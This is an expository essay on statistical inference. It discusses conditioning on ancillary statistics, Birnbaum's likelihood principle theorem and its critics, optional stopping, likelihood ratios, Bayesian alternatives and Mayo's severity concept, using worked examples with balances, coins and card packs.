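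A stricter concept of relevance applies to features that make it unsafe to bet at odds based on coverage. It goes back to Buehler's *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences* (1959). *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) explains that coverage in a "negatively biased relevant subset" must fall short of the stated figure by at least some fixed amount, whatever the true value is. Pairs of observations less than a quarter of a unit apart form such a subset. They make up about 44% of all pairs, and the interval between them contains the centre only one time in seven, wherever the centre is.

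The chemist's heavy tablet shows how much stricter this is. She can recognise readings above 52 milligrams. If the true weight is 48, none of the intervals from those readings contain it, but if it is 60, about 95% of them do. These readings aren't a relevant subset in Buehler's sense, because coverage is too low for some true weights but not for others. That is why she couldn't find the problem with the tablet by analysing the balance alone.

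Relevant subsets also occur in ordinary methods. B. L. Welch and Alice Aspin developed tests for comparing the means of two groups whose variances are unknown and may differ. Their overall error rate is so close to the intended α that Lehmann considers the problem solved for practical purposes. But Fisher found in 1956 that when the two sample variances are equal, the error rate exceeds α by at least a fixed amount, whatever the true variances are. This doesn't show that Welch missed his goal, which was the right average error rate, but it gives a scientist with equal sample variances a reason not to quote that average.

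### The price in power

Welch was an early opponent of Fisher's advice. Cox's discussion of the uniform example in his 2006 book follows Welch's *On Confidence Limits and Sufficiency, with Particular Reference to Parameters of Location* (1939), but Cox reports that Welch himself concluded that the unconditional distribution was the appropriate one for inference, and kept to that conclusion.

The main argument on his side is that conditioning can reduce power. Suppose someone tests whether the centre is 0 or higher, using two observations and an α of 5%. The most powerful test rejects 0 if the smaller observation is above 0.276 or the larger is above 0.5, which would be impossible if the centre were 0. If the centre is 0.7, this test rejects 0 with probability 0.96, compared with 0.93 for a test with an α of 5% at every distance between the observations.

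The extra power has the same source as with the balances. The overall test wrongly rejects 0 about 22% of the time when the observations are almost equal and never when they are more than 0.224 apart, so it makes all these errors on the less informative pairs. For example, it rejects 0 for observations of 0.30 and 0.32, although they are exactly as probable if the centre is 0 as if it is 0.7. The gain in power from 0.93 to 0.96 benefits someone who will use the test many times, but it gives a person with those two observations no reason to think that the centre isn't 0.

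Conditioning can be a greater disadvantage when only a few outcomes are possible. Pearson's first analysis of the shells, now called Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of 5.2%, so a strict 5% rule does not reject. That rule rejects only if at least six of the eight inferior shells fail, which makes its actual error rate about 0.4%, far below the 5% allowed. The argument for conditioning is also less clear here because, as *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) notes, the totals in such a table are not ancillary to the quantity of interest.

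As a remedy, Lehmann suggested using whichever available conditional error rate is closest to 5%, which for the shells would be 5.2%. This gives up a strict limit on α, but hardly anyone studying armour-piercing shells needs one.

Planning is also difficult, because before the coin toss the chemist doesn't know which balance she will use and so can't calculate the power of the test she will end up with. *Optimal Relevant Subset Designs in Nonlinear Models* (2021) describes the same limitation for experiments in general, and proposes accounting for ancillary statistics in stages, as the data come in. Otherwise an investigator has to plan with averages over what might happen. The chemist can plan with the average power of 0.63 and later report an error rate for the balance she used.

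### How far to condition

Wilkinson (1977), in *On Resolving the Controversy in Statistical Inference*, wrote that he knew of no sound counterexamples to the principle of conditioning. But the principle can be hard to apply, partly because an experiment can have more than one ancillary statistic.

Lehmann and Scholz discuss trials with four possible outcomes. Probabilities of $(1+\theta)/5$, $(1-\theta)/5$, $(1-\theta)/5$ and $(2+\theta)/5$ fit the structure they describe. The first two outcomes have a combined probability of 2/5 whatever $\theta$ is, so the number of trials that end in one of them is ancillary. The same is true of the first and third outcomes. But one can't condition on both numbers, because together they carry information about $\theta$. Suppose 20 trials give counts of 5, 1, 5 and 9. If $\theta$ is near zero, the standard error of an efficient estimate is roughly 0.28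 given that 6 trials ended in the first or second outcome, and 0.26 given that 10 ended in the first or third.

Lehmann and Scholz would combine the second and third outcomes, since telling them apart adds no information about $\theta$, and after that no ancillary statistic seems to remain. This is sensible but doesn't resolve every case. Pawitan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, conditioning on a *maximal* ancillary statistic, one that can't be refined further, leaves no relevant subsets. But there may be several maximal ones, and the coverage may depend on which the investigator picks. Two rules have been proposed for this problem, though neither follows from the idea of repetition itself. Cox proposed in 1971 to prefer the ancillary statistic that best separates informative samples from uninformative ones. *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications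 for Characterizing Statistical Evidence* (2022) would instead restrict the candidates so that a single largest one remains.

Deliberate randomisation raises a different problem. In the trial with 60 patients, the p-value of 0.047 was the share of possible divisions into two groups that would have produced a difference at least as large as the one observed. But the division is ancillary, because the investigators made it at random with known probabilities. If they count only repetitions with the same division, they have no other divisions to compare it with, and they need a model of how patients' responses vary to get a p-value. Lehmann and Scholz remark that conditioning here would largely defeat the purpose of randomising.

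Cox's 1971 proposal may explain why tossing a coin to choose a balance seems so different from randomly dividing the patients. One balance is ten times as precise as the other, while most divisions into two groups of 30 are about equally informative as far as anyone can tell. But if nearly all the oldest patients had ended up in one group, the investigators would have good reason to take that into account.

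The chemist could restrict her reference set to weighings on this balance, on a Tuesday, with a reading of exactly 1.4 milligrams. But as Cox wrote in 2006, "If we condition too far, every event is unique", and no frequencies remain to calculate. Statisticians who make predictions about individuals face a similar limit. According to *Conditional Predictive Inference for Missing Outcomes* (2024), users often want a coverage guarantee for a specific group of people rather than an average over everyone. Without assumptions about the distribution of the data, statisticians cannot guarantee coverage for each exact set of characteristics, so they usually settle for guaranteeing it within broader groups.

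### Lehmann's order of priority

In 1993 Lehmann, who had done much to develop Neyman and Pearson's theory, proposed a two-step way to deal with conflicts between power and conditioning. The investigator should first settle the "frame of reference", Lehmann's term for the real or hypothetical series of events that gives a probability its meaning, because error rates and power are undefined without it. She should then look for the most powerful test within that frame.

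On this view the two tests in Cox's example are compatible, because each is the most powerful for its own reference set. Lehmann preferred the overall test for acceptance sampling, where the long-run frequency of errors matters, and the conditional test for science, where only the circumstances at hand matter. Neyman and Pearson had never asked what counts as a repetition of an experiment, and Lehmann saw nothing in their approach that rules out conditional probabilities.

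He admitted that his proposal has a "fundamental gap", since it includes no clear principles for choosing the frame, and he thought the choice would always depend partly on context. Mayo comments that some people will object to treating this as a contest between conditioning and power, because the investigator should have considered the relevant framework from the start. That is good advice for the chemist, who can decide before the coin toss to report results separately for each balance, but it helps less with the four-outcome trials, where she may have no reason to prefer one frame to another.

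In many of the easier cases, the purpose of a test determines which repetitions should count. A laboratory that bears the consequences of every error can count all its weighings, while a customer who receives one certificate wants to know about the balance that weighed his object. Even a strict behaviourist might agree with the customer if the laboratory will have to answer separately to the people whose objects were weighed on the imprecise balance.

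The laboratory may also be able to satisfy both parties. Lehmann allowed the investigator to adjust α to the power available in each case, as long as she states the error rate that results. The laboratory could then keep the cutoffs of the overall test, 1.28 and 0.5 milligrams, and catch the extra 65 heavy objects in every 1,000. But instead of 5%, its certificates should give an α of 10% for an object weighed on the imprecise balance and less than one in a million for one weighed on the precise balance.

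## Stopping rules and the likelihood principle

A chemist who conditions on the balance she used ignores the weighings she might have made on the other one, but she still counts the other readings she might have got on the same balance, because she needs them to calculate an error rate. Someone who accepts the **likelihood principle** ignores those readings too. According to this principle, within a given model, all the evidence in the data about an unknown quantity lies in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value of that quantity. The evidence therefore doesn't depend on results that could have occurred but did not, and it usually doesn't depend on the **stopping rule**, which determines when data collection ends.

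### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. She wants to know whether the coin is fair or favours heads.

If she had planned to toss twelve times, a result at least as extreme would be nine or more heads. Of the 4,096 equally probable sequences of twelve fair tosses, 299 have that many, so the p-value is 0.073. If she had instead planned to toss until the third tail, a result at least as extreme would be nine or more heads before that tail, which happens when the first eleven tosses include at most two tails. Of the 2,048 equally probable sequences of eleven fair tosses, 67 meet that condition, so the p-value is 0.033. Under a strict 5% rule, she would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair on the second plan but not on the first.

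Now let $\theta$ be the coin's probability of heads. The probability of her result is

$$220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3 \quad\text{or}\quad 55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3,$$

for the first and second plans respectively. (There are 220 orders in which nine heads and three tails can fall, and 55 of them end with a tail.) One expression is four times the other whatever $\theta$ is, so the likelihood functions are proportional, and the factor of four cancels out of every likelihood ratio. For example, the result is about 4.8 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time as with a fair one, on either plan.

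Supporters of the likelihood principle find it absurd that the two p-values differ, because the coin and the tosses are the same and only the tosser's intention has changed. If a friend had called the tosser away after the twelfth toss, she would have to decide what she would otherwise have done before she could calculate a p-value.

On the behaviouristic reading, the stopping plan matters because it determines which results can occur and which of them lead to rejection. Two plans are therefore two rules with different error rates. It is harder to say whether the plan also matters on the informative reading.

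### Birnbaum's theorem

Bayesians accept the likelihood principle automatically. Berger and Wolpert (1988) point out in *The Likelihood Principle* that the posterior depends on the experiment only through the likelihood function, as long as the choice of prior doesn't depend on the experiment. Savage started from the principle instead, and said he came to take Bayesian statistics seriously only because he recognised it.

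In 1962 Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two premises that many non-Bayesians already held. According to Giere, Savage called the occasion "momentous in the history of statistics".

The first premise, **conditionality**, is that if a random device unrelated to $\theta$ selects one of two experiments, the evidence about $\theta$ is the same as if the investigator had simply performed the selected one. Many people draw this lesson from Cox's two balances. The second premise, **sufficiency**, is that two outcomes of one experiment are the same evidence about $\theta$ if they have the same sufficient summary. A summary of the data is sufficient if, given the summary, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on $\theta$.

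The coin can illustrate the proof that Berger and Wolpert give:

1. Imagine that the tosser first draws a card from a shuffled pack. If it is red she tosses twelve times, and if it is black she tosses until the third tail.
2. Suppose someone hears only that she got nine heads and three tails. The probability that the card was red is then 220/(220 + 55), or 0.8, whatever $\theta$ is. So a summary that leaves out the colour in this case is sufficient, and "red, nine heads" is the same evidence as "black, nine heads".
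3. By conditionality, "red, nine heads" is the same evidence as nine heads in a plain twelve-toss experiment, and "black, nine heads" is the same evidence as nine heads in a plain experiment that ends at the third tail.
4. So nine heads is the same evidence in both plain experiments.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihood functions. Conversely, the likelihood principle implies both premises. Berger and Wolpert conclude that anyone who rejects the principle must reject one of the premises, and they think nothing in statistics is as obvious as conditionality.

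The principle takes the statistical model for granted, so the tosser can still check whether her tosses were independent without violating it. Under the principle, the stopping rule is irrelevant only if the decision to stop depended on no relevant information beyond the recorded data. If she stopped because she noticed that the coin was bent, that is further evidence.

### Objections to the proof

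Of the two premises, sufficiency lets the tosser discard the colour of the card, while conditionality requires her to use it. Durbin (1970), in *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation Between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*, proposed that investigators should condition only on features that the minimal sufficient statistic retains. It doesn't retain the colour, so the proof fails under this restriction. Birnbaum answered that even this weaker conditionality implied too much of the likelihood principle to be compatible with standard methods.

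Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, accepts both premises but argues that the proof applies them inconsistently. If the tosser's summary leaves out the colour, her p-value must average over the two plans, which gives 0.053 whichever card she drew. The two outcomes are then equivalent, as sufficiency requires. But under conditionality she must ignore the plan she didn't follow and report either 0.073 or 0.033. She can't do both for the same result, and Mayo finds no valid way to conclude from this that 0.073 and 0.033 are the same evidence.

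Bjørnstad (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replied that Mayo had misunderstood the proof. Víctor Peña and James Berger argue more precisely, in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, that Mayo's sufficiency principle concerns the output of a method, such as the averaged p-value of 0.053, while her conditionality principle concerns the conclusion a person finally draws. Birnbaum's premises both concern the final conclusion. Someone who reports 0.073 after a red card and would have reported 0.033 after a black one satisfies Mayo's sufficiency principle but violates Birnbaum's.

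Peña and Berger are right that the conclusion follows from the premises as Birnbaum stated them. But Mayo's example gives a frequentist a reason to reject one of those premises. If error rates are part of the evidence, the colour of the card matters because it determines which error rate applies, even though it provides no information about the coin.

Conditionality is open to a similar doubt. Cox's example supports reasoning from a random selection that took place to the experiment it selected. Birnbaum's proof also reasons in the other direction, from an experiment that was simply performed to an imaginary random selection. According to Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, the statistician Philip Dawid defended the theorem against Mayo by arguing that Cox's principle is an instruction to condition, whereas Birnbaum's is an equivalence that works in both directions. Mayo (2014),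 in *Rejoinder*, insists that she had accepted the equivalence too. In 1975 Birnbaum himself blamed his "unqualified equivalence formulation of conditionality" for leading him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

The statistician Michael Evans objects to how the proof links its steps. Under each premise, certain pairs of results are equivalent, but the proof connects the two results in its conclusion only through a chain of such pairs. Evans (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, argues that treating all results linked by such chains as equivalent is an additional assumption that needs its own justification. In a lecture, *Theory of Statistical Inference*, Evans (2026) illustrates this with whole numbers that share a factor greater than 1. The numbers 3 and 6 share one, and so do 6 and 8, but 3 and 8 don't. If numbers linked by a chain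 counted as equivalent, every whole number above 1 would be equivalent to every other.

Peña and Berger reply that Birnbaum was talking about sameness of evidence. If one result is the same evidence as a second, and the second is the same evidence as a third, then the first must be the same evidence as the third. This seems correct. The comparison with numbers is misleading because sharing a factor isn't a kind of sameness.

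Evans gives a better example, in which an investigator can condition on either of two ancillary statistics. The likelihood ratio is 2 on both analyses, but if the favoured hypothesis is true, her estimate is correct half the time on one analysis and a third of the time on the other. Conditionality implies that each analysis provides the same evidence as the original experiment, and therefore that both provide the same evidence. A frequentist who thinks the two analyses differ as evidence can't accept conditionality in this general form.

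Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved a version of the theorem for finite experiments in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also proved that general conditionality is enough without sufficiency, since a chain of four conditioning steps can join any two results with proportional likelihoods. They note that once a single function represents evidence, equality passes along the chain automatically. The proof assumes that conditioning leaves the evidence equal, and whether it does remains open.

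Vos disputes the conclusion rather than the proof. He argues that a likelihood function assigns values to probability distributions, and that parameters such as $\theta$ are only labels for them. The twelve-toss plan and the third-tail plan involve different distributions, so their likelihood functions aren't comparable. Equating them because they share a label would be like treating fifty Canadian dollars as worth fifty US dollars. The analogy is weak for the coin, however, because $\theta$ is the probability of heads on a single toss, which means the same thing on both plans, and the tosser wants to know about the coin rather than about either distribution.

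### The law of likelihood

The likelihood principle determines which results are equivalent as evidence but does not measure how strong the evidence is. Royall supplied a measure in a 1997 book, building on Hacking's work. By his **law of likelihood**, data favour one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly.

He used the law to answer only one of his three questions, how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another, and treated what to believe and what to do as separate questions. The nine heads favour a coin that lands heads 75% of the time over a fair one by 4.8 to 1, even if the coin came from a bank and the tosser still believes it is fair.

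One of Royall's own examples shows how much depends on this separation. Someone shuffles a pack of cards and turns over the top one, the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 with a normal pack and 1 with a trick pack of 52 aces of diamonds. By the law of likelihood, the card favours the trick pack by 52 to 1. Any other card would favour a trick pack made up of that card just as strongly, so it seems one can always find strong evidence against a normal pack. Royall answered that this objection confuses evidence with belief, because the evidence is strong but not strong enough to overcome what people already believe about packs of cards.

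Mayo rejects this answer in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), but a short calculation supports part of it. Suppose one pack in 1,000 is a trick pack, and each of the 52 kinds is equally common. The ace of diamonds makes its own kind of trick pack 52 times as probable relative to a normal pack, and it rules out the other 51 kinds. These effects cancel exactly, so the probability that the pack is some kind of trick pack is still 1 in 1,000. The ratio of 52 is correct for that one comparison, but it isn't evidence that the pack is abnormal. Readers could easily think it is if a report gives only the ratio, for a hypothesis nobody had thought of before the card appeared.

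### Sampling until the result looks good

Choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data becomes a more serious problem when the investigator can also choose when to stop collecting data. Suppose her measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of zero, though she doesn't know the mean. She tests the hypothesis that the mean is zero at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops if she rejects it. Her chance of wrongly rejecting it is about 14%, rising to about 19% with ten batches.

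If a researcher can keep adding data and testing without limit, she is certain to reject the null hypothesis eventually, even if it is true. Each time she multiplies the size of her sample by a hundred, the old data make up only 1% of the total. Her new test is therefore almost independent of the previous one and has about a 5% chance of rejecting, and she can repeat this as many times as she needs.

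Mayo describes an investigator who checks the average after every measurement and stops when it is first 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens at the 169th. A colleague who had fixed the sample size at 169 and got the same average of 0.151 would have the same likelihood function and a p-value of 0.05. But if the true mean is zero, the first investigator has roughly a 40% chance of stopping by that point. Cox thought this example "is enough to refute the strong likelihood principle" when the question is whether the data are consistent with zero. Berger and Wolpert agree that stopping when the data look good can be a serious error if the investigator then reports an ordinary significance level, but they blame the significance level.

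Likelihood ratios are somewhat harder to exploit. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) shows that in coin tossing a p-value of 0.05 can't correspond to a likelihood ratio above 6.8. The same number applies to Mayo's example. If the average is $z$ standard errors from zero, the mean that fits the data best beats zero by a ratio of

$$e^{z^2/2},$$

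which is 6.8 when $z$ is 1.96 and 90 when $z$ is 3.

The investigator can still get the likelihood ratio of 90 if she keeps sampling until the average is three standard errors from zero. She is certain to succeed eventually, even though the true mean is zero, but her chance of succeeding within a million measurements is only about 13%. When she stopped, the likelihood function would be the same as if she had fixed the sample size in advance, so by the likelihood principle her evidence would be just as strong.

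She can't do this against an alternative that she fixes in advance. The bound that protected the geneticist with two fully specified hypotheses, a chance of at most $1/k$ of getting a ratio of $k$ or more against a true hypothesis, also holds under repeated looks. Only one of the data sequences that end when the ratio first reaches 90 can occur, so their probabilities under the alternative add up to at most 1. Each sequence is at most one ninetieth as probable under the tested hypothesis, so if that hypothesis is true, her chance of ever reaching 90 is at most 1 in 90, however often she looks. The bound doesn't apply to the best-fitting mean, because that alternative changes as the data accumulate. At three standard errors, it is 0.3 after 100 measurements and 0.03 after 10,000.

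### Why Birnbaum changed his mind

By 1968 Birnbaum considered the likelihood principle plausible "only in the simplest case", with two hypotheses that the investigator has specified in advance, which is the case in which the bound protects her. In other cases, he wrote, the principle allows interpretations that "can be seriously misleading with high probability". Optional stopping was one of his examples. An investigator who samples until she has a likelihood ratio of 90 against a true hypothesis will report strong evidence against it with probability 1. This clearly violates his confidence concept.

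In a letter to *Nature* titled *Statistical Methods in Scientific Inference*, Birnbaum (1970) extended the objection to Bayesian methods. He reported that many people regarded these methods' lack of control over misleading interpretations as "a decisive inadequacy".

Hacking gave up likelihood at about the same time, influenced by a variant of another of Birnbaum's counterexamples. In a 1972 passage quoted in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon'* (2015), he wrote that he couldn't take the log-likelihood number "as an objective measure of anything".

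Michael Lew, who defends likelihood, read the two works that Birnbaum's letter cites and found only two substantive criticisms. One was that likelihood methods disagree with Neyman's confidence intervals, which Lew thought could equally count against the intervals. The other relied on comparing the likelihoods of two models with different numbers of parameters on a single data point. Lew calls this a mistake, because a likelihood is only proportional to a probability, and the unknown constants of proportionality may differ between models. Royall's comparison of two packs of cards seems legitimate, though, since both hypotheses assign a definite probability to the same card. Lew does not list optional stopping among the criticisms, although Mayo traces that example to one of the two works.

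Likelihoodists have a better answer, which is to look at the whole likelihood function. The average of 0.151 from 169 measurements favours a mean of 0.151 over zero by 6.8 to 1, but it also favours zero over a mean of 0.5 by more than 4,000 to 1. A reader who sees both ratios will conclude the mean is close to zero, which is true. The same applies to the investigator who stops at three standard errors after a very long time, because the means her data favour over zero are all tiny.

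This is convincing when the reader wants to know roughly how large the mean is. It is less convincing when zero has a special meaning, such as no linkage between two genes. A geneticist who reports a ratio of 90 in favour of very slight linkage over none will mislead her colleagues if the genes are not linked.

### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian who takes zero seriously gives it a positive prior probability and spreads the rest over the other possible means. She then compares zero with a weighted average of the alternatives instead of the one that fits best. If her weights follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio against zero after $n$ measurements is

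$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}\right).$$

For Mayo's 169 measurements, this ratio is about 0.52 when the average is just significant at the 5% level, so such an average slightly favours zero. After 10,000 measurements, an average three standard errors from zero gives a ratio of 0.9, and the average would have to be about 4.3 standard errors from zero for the ratio to reach 90.

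Because she chose the weights in advance, the weighted average is a fixed alternative, and the bound of 1 in 90 applies to it even if her weights are badly wrong. E-values rest on the same kind of guarantee. So Birnbaum's complaint was too sweeping, at least for a tested hypothesis that fixes all the probabilities. If the tested hypothesis covers a range of values, the bound holds only on average over the prior within that range, and an investigator may be misled more often than 1 time in 90 at some of those values.

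A Bayesian who spreads her prior smoothly over all the means, with no extra probability on zero, has less protection. She can sample until her 95% posterior interval excludes zero, and she will eventually succeed even if the mean is zero. Her intervals would still contain the true mean 95% of the time if true means were drawn repeatedly from her prior, because a mean of exactly zero would practically never come up. She can say that she should have put extra probability on zero if she thought it a real possibility. That is a fair answer to someone who shares her prior, but a reader who suspects that the mean is exactly zero has good reason to ask how she decided to stop.

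Some Bayesians use priors that depend on the sampling plan. Jeffreys's rule, for example, derives a default prior from the design of the experiment. For the nine heads and three tails, it gives a posterior mean for $\theta$ of 0.73 if the plan was to toss twelve times and 0.76 if the plan was to stop at the third tail. Mayo quotes a concession in a Bayesian textbook that users of such priors "have to live with some violations" of the likelihood principle.

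Berger and Wolpert see the irrelevance of stopping rules as a practical advantage, particularly in clinical trials, where investigators often have reasons to change the protocol midway. But even someone who agrees with them about evidence may need to know the stopping rule. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger, who defends Birnbaum's proof, suggests that a frequentist can accept its conclusion and still object to methods that don't control long-run error rates (Gandenberger and Hennig 2013, *Blogging Birnbaum's Proof*). He also urges caution about using such proofs to argue against frequentist methods in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*. A drug regulator could agree that two trials with proportional likelihoods are equally good evidence about a drug, and still refuse to let companies test at the 5% level as often as they like, because allowing this would let more useless drugs through.

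## Error rates as a measure of how well a claim was tested

A drug regulator who forbids repeated testing uses error rates to control what happens over many drugs. Deborah Mayo thinks error rates also matter when interpreting a single trial, because they show how likely the trial was to expose a mistake if there was one.

In *Behavioristic, Evidentialist, and Learning Models of Statistical Testing*, Mayo (1985) divided the debate over statistical tests into two camps. The behavioural camp follows Neyman, while the evidential camp wants a number for how strongly data support a hypothesis, such as a degree of belief or confirmation. The evidential camp granted that tests might suit a factory, but reached absurd conclusions when it read significance levels as measures of support. With a large enough sample, for example, a test will very probably reject a hypothesis at the 2% level even if the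 truth differs from it by a trivial amount.

Mayo replied that the critics had never justified their premise that a test is useful to science only if it yields a measure of support. She proposed treating tests as instruments for detecting discrepancies. In her example, two fishermen are looking for lakes with longer fish than their usual lake, where the average length is 12 inches and the standard deviation is 2. Mr Coarse catches 25 fish in one new lake, and they average 12.8 inches. Mr Powers catches 1,600 in another, and they average 12.1. In each case, a sample of the same size from the usual lake would have so large an average only about 2% of the time. But if a lake's fish averaged 12.2 inches, such samples would reach Mr Coarse's average only 7% of the time and Mr Powers's 98% of the time. Mr Coarse therefore has good grounds for thinking that the fish in his lake average more than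 12.2 inches, but Mr Powers has no such grounds for his.

Mayo avoided the word "evidential" for this approach because people associated it with numerical measures of support, though she granted that it fits in a looser sense. Her approach belongs to the informative reading, since the fishermen use the frequencies to learn about the lakes they fished that day.

### When a result counts against a hypothesis

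Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, turned this reasoning into a principle. Under it, data are strong evidence against a hypothesis if and only if, were the hypothesis true, the result would very probably have been closer to what the hypothesis predicts. A small p-value, if properly calculated, therefore counts as strong evidence against the hypothesis.

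People who follow this principle will seldom reject true hypotheses, but Mayo and Cox give a different reason for following it. They imagine a man who weighs himself on several well-calibrated scales at the start and end of some period and finds almost no change. He can conclude that he has gained very little. His method would rarely mislead him in the long run, but his conclusion is sound this time because the scales would have shown a gain if there had been one.

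The principle uses the observed result, unlike Birnbaum's pair of error probabilities. Under the principle, finding eight defective lamps is therefore much stronger evidence against a batch than finding three.

The "if" half of the principle is less secure than the "only if" half. According to the principle, Lindley's measurement of 0.99 is strong evidence against H1, because a lower result would occur 99% of the time if H1 were true. Yet 0.99 is equally probable under both of his hypotheses. Mayo and Cox can answer that error rates must be as relevant as possible to the case at hand. If the investigator compares the result only with measurements between 0.9 and 1.0, the p-value rises from 1% to 10%. The principle therefore depends on choosing the right reference set, and Mayo and Cox set aside the difficulties of that choice as more technical than conceptual.

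### Severity

*Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) extended the idea from rejecting a hypothesis to inferring a particular claim. A claim passes a **severe** test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have given a result that agrees less well if the claim were false. For example, a high exam mark is good evidence that a student knows the material if students who don't know it rarely score so well.

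Suppose an investigator observes a mean of $\bar{x}$ with a standard error of $s$, and wants to claim that the true mean $\mu$ is greater than some value $\mu_1$. The severity of the claim is

$$\text{SEV}(\mu > \mu_1) = P(\bar{X} \le \bar{x};\ \mu = \mu_1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar{x}-\mu_1}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the area to the left of $z$ under a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The claim is false for every true mean up to $\mu_1$. The formula uses $\mu_1$ itself because, of all these cases, that is the one in which a high result is most likely.

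The chemist's imprecise balance has a standard error of 1 milligram for a single reading. If one reading is 2 milligrams over an object's nominal weight, the p-value for the hypothesis of no excess is 0.023. She would get the same p-value if she took a hundred readings and they averaged 0.2 milligrams over the nominal weight, since the standard error of the average would be 0.1 milligrams.

| Claim: the true excess is more than | Severity, one reading of 2 mg | Severity, 100 readings averaging 0.2 mg |
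|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 mg | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 mg | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 mg | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 1 mg | 0.84 | practically 0 |
| 2 mg | 0.50 | practically 0 |
| 3 mg | 0.16 | practically 0 |

A test at the 2.5% level rejects the hypothesis in both cases. It would also reject it for a single reading of 5 milligrams, although the claim that the excess is more than 3 milligrams would then have a severity of 0.98 instead of 0.16. The table also shows why a given p-value indicates a smaller discrepancy when the sample is larger. Mayo and Spanos note that, according to a 1963 study by Rosenthal and Gaito, psychological researchers tended to take the same p-value as stronger evidence against the hypothesis when the sample was larger.

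Severity also refines Neyman's advice to check a test's power before treating a non-rejection as confirmation. The 2.5% test rejects when a single reading is above 1.96 milligrams, and its power against an excess of 1 milligram is only 0.17. By Neyman's standard, no reading below the cutoff is good evidence that the excess is no more than 1 milligram. But a reading of −1 is much better evidence for that claim than a reading of 1.95. If the excess were 1 milligram, the balance would give a reading above −1 about 98% of the time and one above 1.95 only 17% of the time. Mayo and Spanos use these probabilities as the claim's severity for each of the two readings.

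The chemist could also get these numbers by calculating one-sided confidence limits at many levels. For example, her 84% lower limit for the reading of 2 milligrams is 1 milligram. Mayo and Spanos object to the usual practice of reporting a single interval, because readers treat all the values inside it alike. Her 97.5% interval includes everything above 0.04 milligrams, but the claim that the excess is more than 2.5 milligrams has a severity of only 0.31.

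### Objections to severity

If the chemist spreads her prior probability evenly over all possible weights, the posterior probability that the excess is more than 1 milligram is 0.84, which equals the severity of that claim. The same holds for every row of the table. A Bayesian might therefore say that severity is a posterior probability based on a prior that nobody has defended.

Mayo and Spanos answer that severity describes the whole test, including the claim under examination. It measures "how well probed" a hypothesis is, not "how probable". Severity and posterior probability can have different values when the investigator's procedure is less simple. Mayo's investigator who stopped at her 169th measurement has the same flat-prior posterior as the colleague who had planned on 169. But the claim that the mean isn't zero has a severity of 0.95 for the colleague and only about 0.6 for her,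 because she had roughly a 40% chance of stopping by then if the mean was zero.

This answer raises another objection, that severity violates the likelihood principle. Error statisticians (Mayo's name for people who use error rates in this way) accept the charge and count it in severity's favour, because they think a measure of how well someone has tested a claim should change when she gives herself more chances to succeed. This will not persuade anyone already convinced of the likelihood principle, but the charge is no reason for anyone else to give up severity.

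The objection about base rates is more damaging. Tablets from the chemist's production line weigh 48 milligrams on average. If one of them gives a reading of 52, the claim that it weighs more than 50 has a severity of 0.98, but only half of the tablets with that reading weigh more than 50.

Critics, including Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein, object that severity conflicts with posterior probabilities. Mayo and Spanos reply briefly that these critics apply a different criterion, which serves the error statistician's goals less well. Mayo and Cox add that background knowledge usually enters an inquiry through the choice of question, the design and the interpretation of the results, rather than through a probability for the hypothesis.

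That is reasonable for a physical constant but unconvincing for the tablet, because the factory's records are frequencies that even Neyman would have used. Heavy tablets are rare, so the chemist would be unwise to infer the claim. A defender could accept this and say that the weighing still tested the claim well, but Mayo and Spanos use severity to decide whether to infer a claim.

Severity can also seem too high when the true mean could plausibly be exactly zero, as with linkage between genes. The claim that the mean is above zero has a severity of 0.98 whenever the average is two standard errors above it, however large the sample. But if a Bayesian gives zero its own prior probability and uses the same bell curve of alternatives as before, such an average from 10,000 measurements favours zero by about 14 to 1. Mayo and Spanos would reply that the data support only a very small discrepancy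 from zero, but that doesn't help a geneticist who wants to know whether there is any linkage at all.

### Searching through the data

In a comic strip by Randall Munroe, scientists test whether jelly beans cause acne and find no link. They then test twenty colours separately, and only green gives a p-value below 0.05. A newspaper reports the link between green jelly beans and acne on its front page.

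If jelly beans of every colour are harmless and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

Mayo and Cox discuss the same situation, in which an investigator runs twenty tests and reports only the smallest p-value, about 0.05. By their principle, this isn't strong evidence of a real effect, because chance alone would produce a p-value that small in at least one of the twenty tests 64% of the time. They add that their concern is how poorly this procedure distinguishes a real effect from a chance one in this particular case, rather than how often such investigators make false announcements.

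The investigator can correct the p-value by calculating the probability that the smallest of twenty p-values would be as low as the one she found, which is $1-(1-p)^{20}$. If her smallest p-value is 0.05, the adjusted value is 0.64. If it is 0.001, the adjusted value is 0.02, so a search can still produce good evidence if the smallest p-value is low enough.

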